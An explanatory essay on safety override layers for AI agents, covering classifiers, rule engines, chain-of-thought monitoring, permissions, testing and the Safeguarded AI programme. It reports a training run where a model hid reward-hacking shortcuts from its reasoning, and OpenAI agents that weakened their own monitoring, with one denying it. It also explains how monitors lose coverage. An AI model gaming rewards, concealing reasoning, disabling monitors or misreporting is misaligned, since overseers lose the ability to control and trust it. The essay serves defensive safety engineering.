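A classifier's detection rate is less informative when people keep searching for gaps, because the rate depends on how hard they try. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore measures how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand queries and how long they took to find them. The production version did best of the four designs on robustness and cost the least to run.

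False alarms are easier to measure. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, the 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

A false-alarm rate of 0.38 percent can still mean that most alarms are false. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches it, the classifier also refuses about 38 harmless ones. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a task would encounter a false alarm much sooner. If each call had an independent 0.38 percent chance of a false alarm, a task of 200 calls would have a 53 percent chance of at least one interruption.

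Developers may turn off an override layer altogether if it interrupts too often. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a paper on translating written instructions into enforceable rules, reports from field testing that overly strict rules lead developers to disable protections entirely.

### What counts as a sensor

A rule on an agent's tool calls has access to the tool's name, its arguments and whatever records the engineers supply, but not to physical sensors such as sonar or a pressure gauge. How much this information reveals depends largely on how the engineers designed the tools.

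*Tether* (2026) compares several ways to write a rule meant to prevent an agent from uploading a file copied from a confidential table of servers, unless the copy has since been overwritten. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, each call includes the name of the file it affects, and the rule can track the copy from one name to the next. If the agent has only a general command line, each event is a line of text that could do almost anything, and the rule can only approximate the same intent. The logic can be equally sound in both cases, but sensor coverage is lower with the command line.

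A rule that checks one call at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over several. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and passes a summary to another agent, which emails it to a customer. Neither call looks wrong by itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which records which events depend on which, including across agents, so a rule can trace the email back to the file. *Sapien* (2026) handles sequences by compiling a policy into an automaton, a program with a fixed set of states. It checks each proposed call against the current state and updates the state when the result comes back.

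The records may also be wrong. If an agent writes "the customer has confirmed" and the layer accepts this as a fact, the layer is relying on the model it is supposed to check. *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this by accepting facts only from actual tool results and from what the user wrote. Its checks take microseconds and involve no language model. The layer could still accept a false statement from a web page or database, because the statement would arrive in an actual tool result.

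A text classifier can use tone, context and stated intentions that no rule has a field for, but it is limited to what is in the text. A linear probe uses the model's internal activations, which may carry information that the text does not. Neither can detect a fact that never reached the model, such as the true owner of Bob's account.

### When training changes what the sensor can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, the *chain of thought*, is attractive to monitor because it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out with a tool call. Google monitors both the reasoning and the actions of its Gemini models, and a response team follows up on the alerts. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google counts monitoring the reasoning among its most effective techniques.

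Dragan and Popa (2026) announced the safety work on Google's newest model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) contains an unusually direct measurement of how this sensor can degrade. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* also reached the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

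The passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes from the report gives the results. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

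In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

If a monitor read only the model's reasoning and caught every shortcut mentioned there, its sensor coverage would have fallen from 88.8 to 63.6 percent without any change to the monitor. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, the monitor would have caught 888 and missed 112. If shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as suspicious features did, the model would take 1,260 in a similar period at the end, and the monitor would catch 801 and miss 459. Alarms would fall by a tenth while misses quadrupled, so anyone who judged safety by the number of alarms would conclude that the model had improved.

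Ice disabled the sensors near Perpignan, whereas here training weakened the link between the agent's behaviour and the monitor's reading, because it penalised writing openly about a shortcut. Google says it therefore avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. thezvi notes that indirect pressure may still make reasoning harder to monitor.

### Keeping the layer outside the agent's permissions

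Unlike a garage door with an electric eye, a coding agent may be able to edit the software that monitors it, because that software consists of files and settings like the ones the agent works on.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during routine coding tasks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission, and that one wrongly denied it afterwards. OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring.

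For an engineer designing the layer, why the agents made the change matters less than whether they could make it, because the monitor is disabled whether they misunderstood or deliberately evaded it. OpenAI also described a wider gap in enforcement. In several cases, an agent had started a new workload with monitoring turned off. The agent was still monitored but the workload was not, so the layer's sensor coverage depended on the agent's choices.

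Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its automatic reviewer, which is compulsory for all internal use of its Codex coding agent, specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI had already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, so this fix still relies on the reviewer's judgement. The company also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. This plan applies the "de-energise to trip" principle to monitoring.

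Permissions enforced by the operating system offer a firmer barrier. When a program tries to open a file or a network connection, the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, checks whether the program's account has permission. If the agent's account lacks permission to change the monitor's files or stop the monitor's processes, the agent cannot do so, however it interprets its instructions. The same method closes the side route in the payment example. If only a separate payment service holds the bank password, a script written by the agent cannot log in to the bank.

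These permissions are coarse. The kernel can prevent a program from contacting the bank, but it cannot determine which Bob should receive the money. Engineers therefore need both permissions that force every payment through one tool and a rule that checks the calls to that tool. The permissions also have to cover everything the agent launches. An administrator who gives the agent broad rights to save time removes the barrier.

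### What a proof of the rule engine covers

A rule engine is small enough to verify. *ActGov* (2026) describes the structure clearly. The language model works from the whole history of the task, but the rule layer first reduces that history and the proposed call to a short record *r*. A function *V* then compares the record with the policy *P*, and the tool runs if and only if

*V*(*r*, *P*) = allow.

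A proof can show that the engine computes *V* correctly, always gives the same answer for the same record, and never runs a tool without permission. It can also show that the engine is *fail-closed*, meaning that it blocks the call if it breaks down. The proof takes the record *r* as given, as the proofs about aircraft took the sensed state as given.

The policy *P* may also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic set of rules may still be incomplete, and *NOMOS* notes that a layer without judgement will carry out a policy's defects exactly as written. If a company's policy forbids refunds above $500 but sets no limit on the number of smaller ones, an engine that enforces it perfectly will allow ten refunds of $400.

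Rules for language-model agents can easily end up with triggers that can never hold. If a developer renames the Transfer tool to SendPayment and forgets to update the rule, the sentence "whenever the agent calls Transfer, the layer checks the recipient" remains true only because the agent never calls Transfer again. Software can catch this by comparing every tool name in the rules with the list of tools the agent has. The verifier in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* makes a similar check, which prevents the language model that drafts the rules from referring to things that don't exist. It is harder to check that the rules cover every tool that can move money, because somebody has to work out which tools those are.

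### Planted test cases

Engineers can test the whole layer by planting cases with a known correct answer. For the payment agent, they could replace the bank with a simulated one, insert transfers to strangers into the stream of tool calls, and count how many of those transfers the layer stops.

If the layer catches all of 300 independent test cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 percent, by the 3/*p* rule. The bound applies only to demands like the ones in the test. If the cases consist of 100 transfers, 100 emails and 100 file deletions, the result supports a miss rate below about 1 percent for that mix but only below about 3 percent for transfers alone, and it provides no bound for purchases.

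AgentSpec's rules for a household robot let none of the 250 dangerous test tasks through, which would put the miss rate below about 1.2 percent if the tasks were an independent sample of real demands. But the people who wrote the rules knew the kinds of danger in advance, so the tasks did not fairly represent dangers that nobody had thought of. *ToolGuardian* recommends scenarios written by people who did not write the rules.

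It also recommends *mutation tests*, in which engineers deliberately break a rule and rerun the test cases. For example, they might reverse the family check, so that the layer asks for confirmation of payments to relatives and lets payments to strangers through. If every planted case still passes, the cases were not testing that rule. A Buncefield technician might have checked the periodic test in a similar way, by disabling the tank's switch to see whether the test detected the fault.

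The point where engineers insert a test case also determines how much of the chain it covers. A case fed straight into the rule engine tests the rules, but not whether the harness sends every call to the engine. The Buncefield lever had the same weakness, because it tested the alarm circuit without the float. A case that starts with a scripted tool call in the harness covers more, and one that starts with a request to the agent covers more still, although the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. Engineers should also include harmless cases, because a layer that blocked everything would pass every test that used only dangerous ones.

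### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to go beyond checks on individual tool calls and prove limits on the harm that an AI system can cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
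- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In a "gatekeeper" based on this idea, an AI system's proposal takes effect only if it comes with such a proof. The gatekeeper is an override layer whose trigger condition is the absence of a valid proof, so it blocks by default. Finding the proof may be extremely difficult, but an untrusted AI system can do it, and a small trusted program can check the result.

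Critics object that harm is hard to specify and the world hard to model. The designers of ACAS X could define a near midair collision as a distance in feet. No comparable definition exists for an agent that sends emails, because the harm depends on who reads them and what they do next. To predict that, a world model would have to include human behaviour. Uncertainty about the model also weakens the proof. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the world model omits something important, the combined limit is slightly above 1 percent.

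Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) favour formal methods, but in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* they list specifications and the accuracy of abstract models among the open problems for cars, drones and robots that use large AI models. They recommend proving properties of the parts and interfaces that engineers can specify, and using a Simplex switch to change to a verified backup while the machine is running.

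Nora Ammann, one of the authors of the 2024 proposal, now directs Safeguarded AI, a British research programme based on it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts that as proofs become easier, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions. The programme's plans contain several replies to the objection:

- A specification need not define harm in general. It can limit how much more likely a particular bad outcome becomes than if the system did nothing.
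- A world model need not predict everything exactly. It can include ranges of outcomes and uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability.
- People can audit specifications with the help of software that searches for hidden assumptions and awkward cases.
- A monitor can compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs, and raise an alarm when they disagree.

These replies are strongest for bounded systems, such as a controller that balances an electricity grid. They help less with a general-purpose agent, because someone still has to list the bad outcomes. A runtime monitor can expose a wrong model only if the error affects something it measures.

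### Safeguarded AI since its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, directed by David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The programme aimed to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that general AI models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the team would have developed would probably soon arrive anyway. It moved the £18 million for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

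Safeguarded AI has also changed its wider aim. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where a specification can be as precise as "this program never writes outside its own memory". In an earlier American programme, systems built on a formally verified kernel called seL4, including one in a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Formally verifying software has usually become much harder as systems grow, and Safeguarded AI is testing whether AI can reduce the work.

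ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new research projects, which share £22 million, on proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Some of these projects are about containing AI agents, and could make operating-system permissions of the kind described above more reliable. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, not to the difficulty of specifying harm. Still, the programme's first applications are in a field where harm is easiest to specify.
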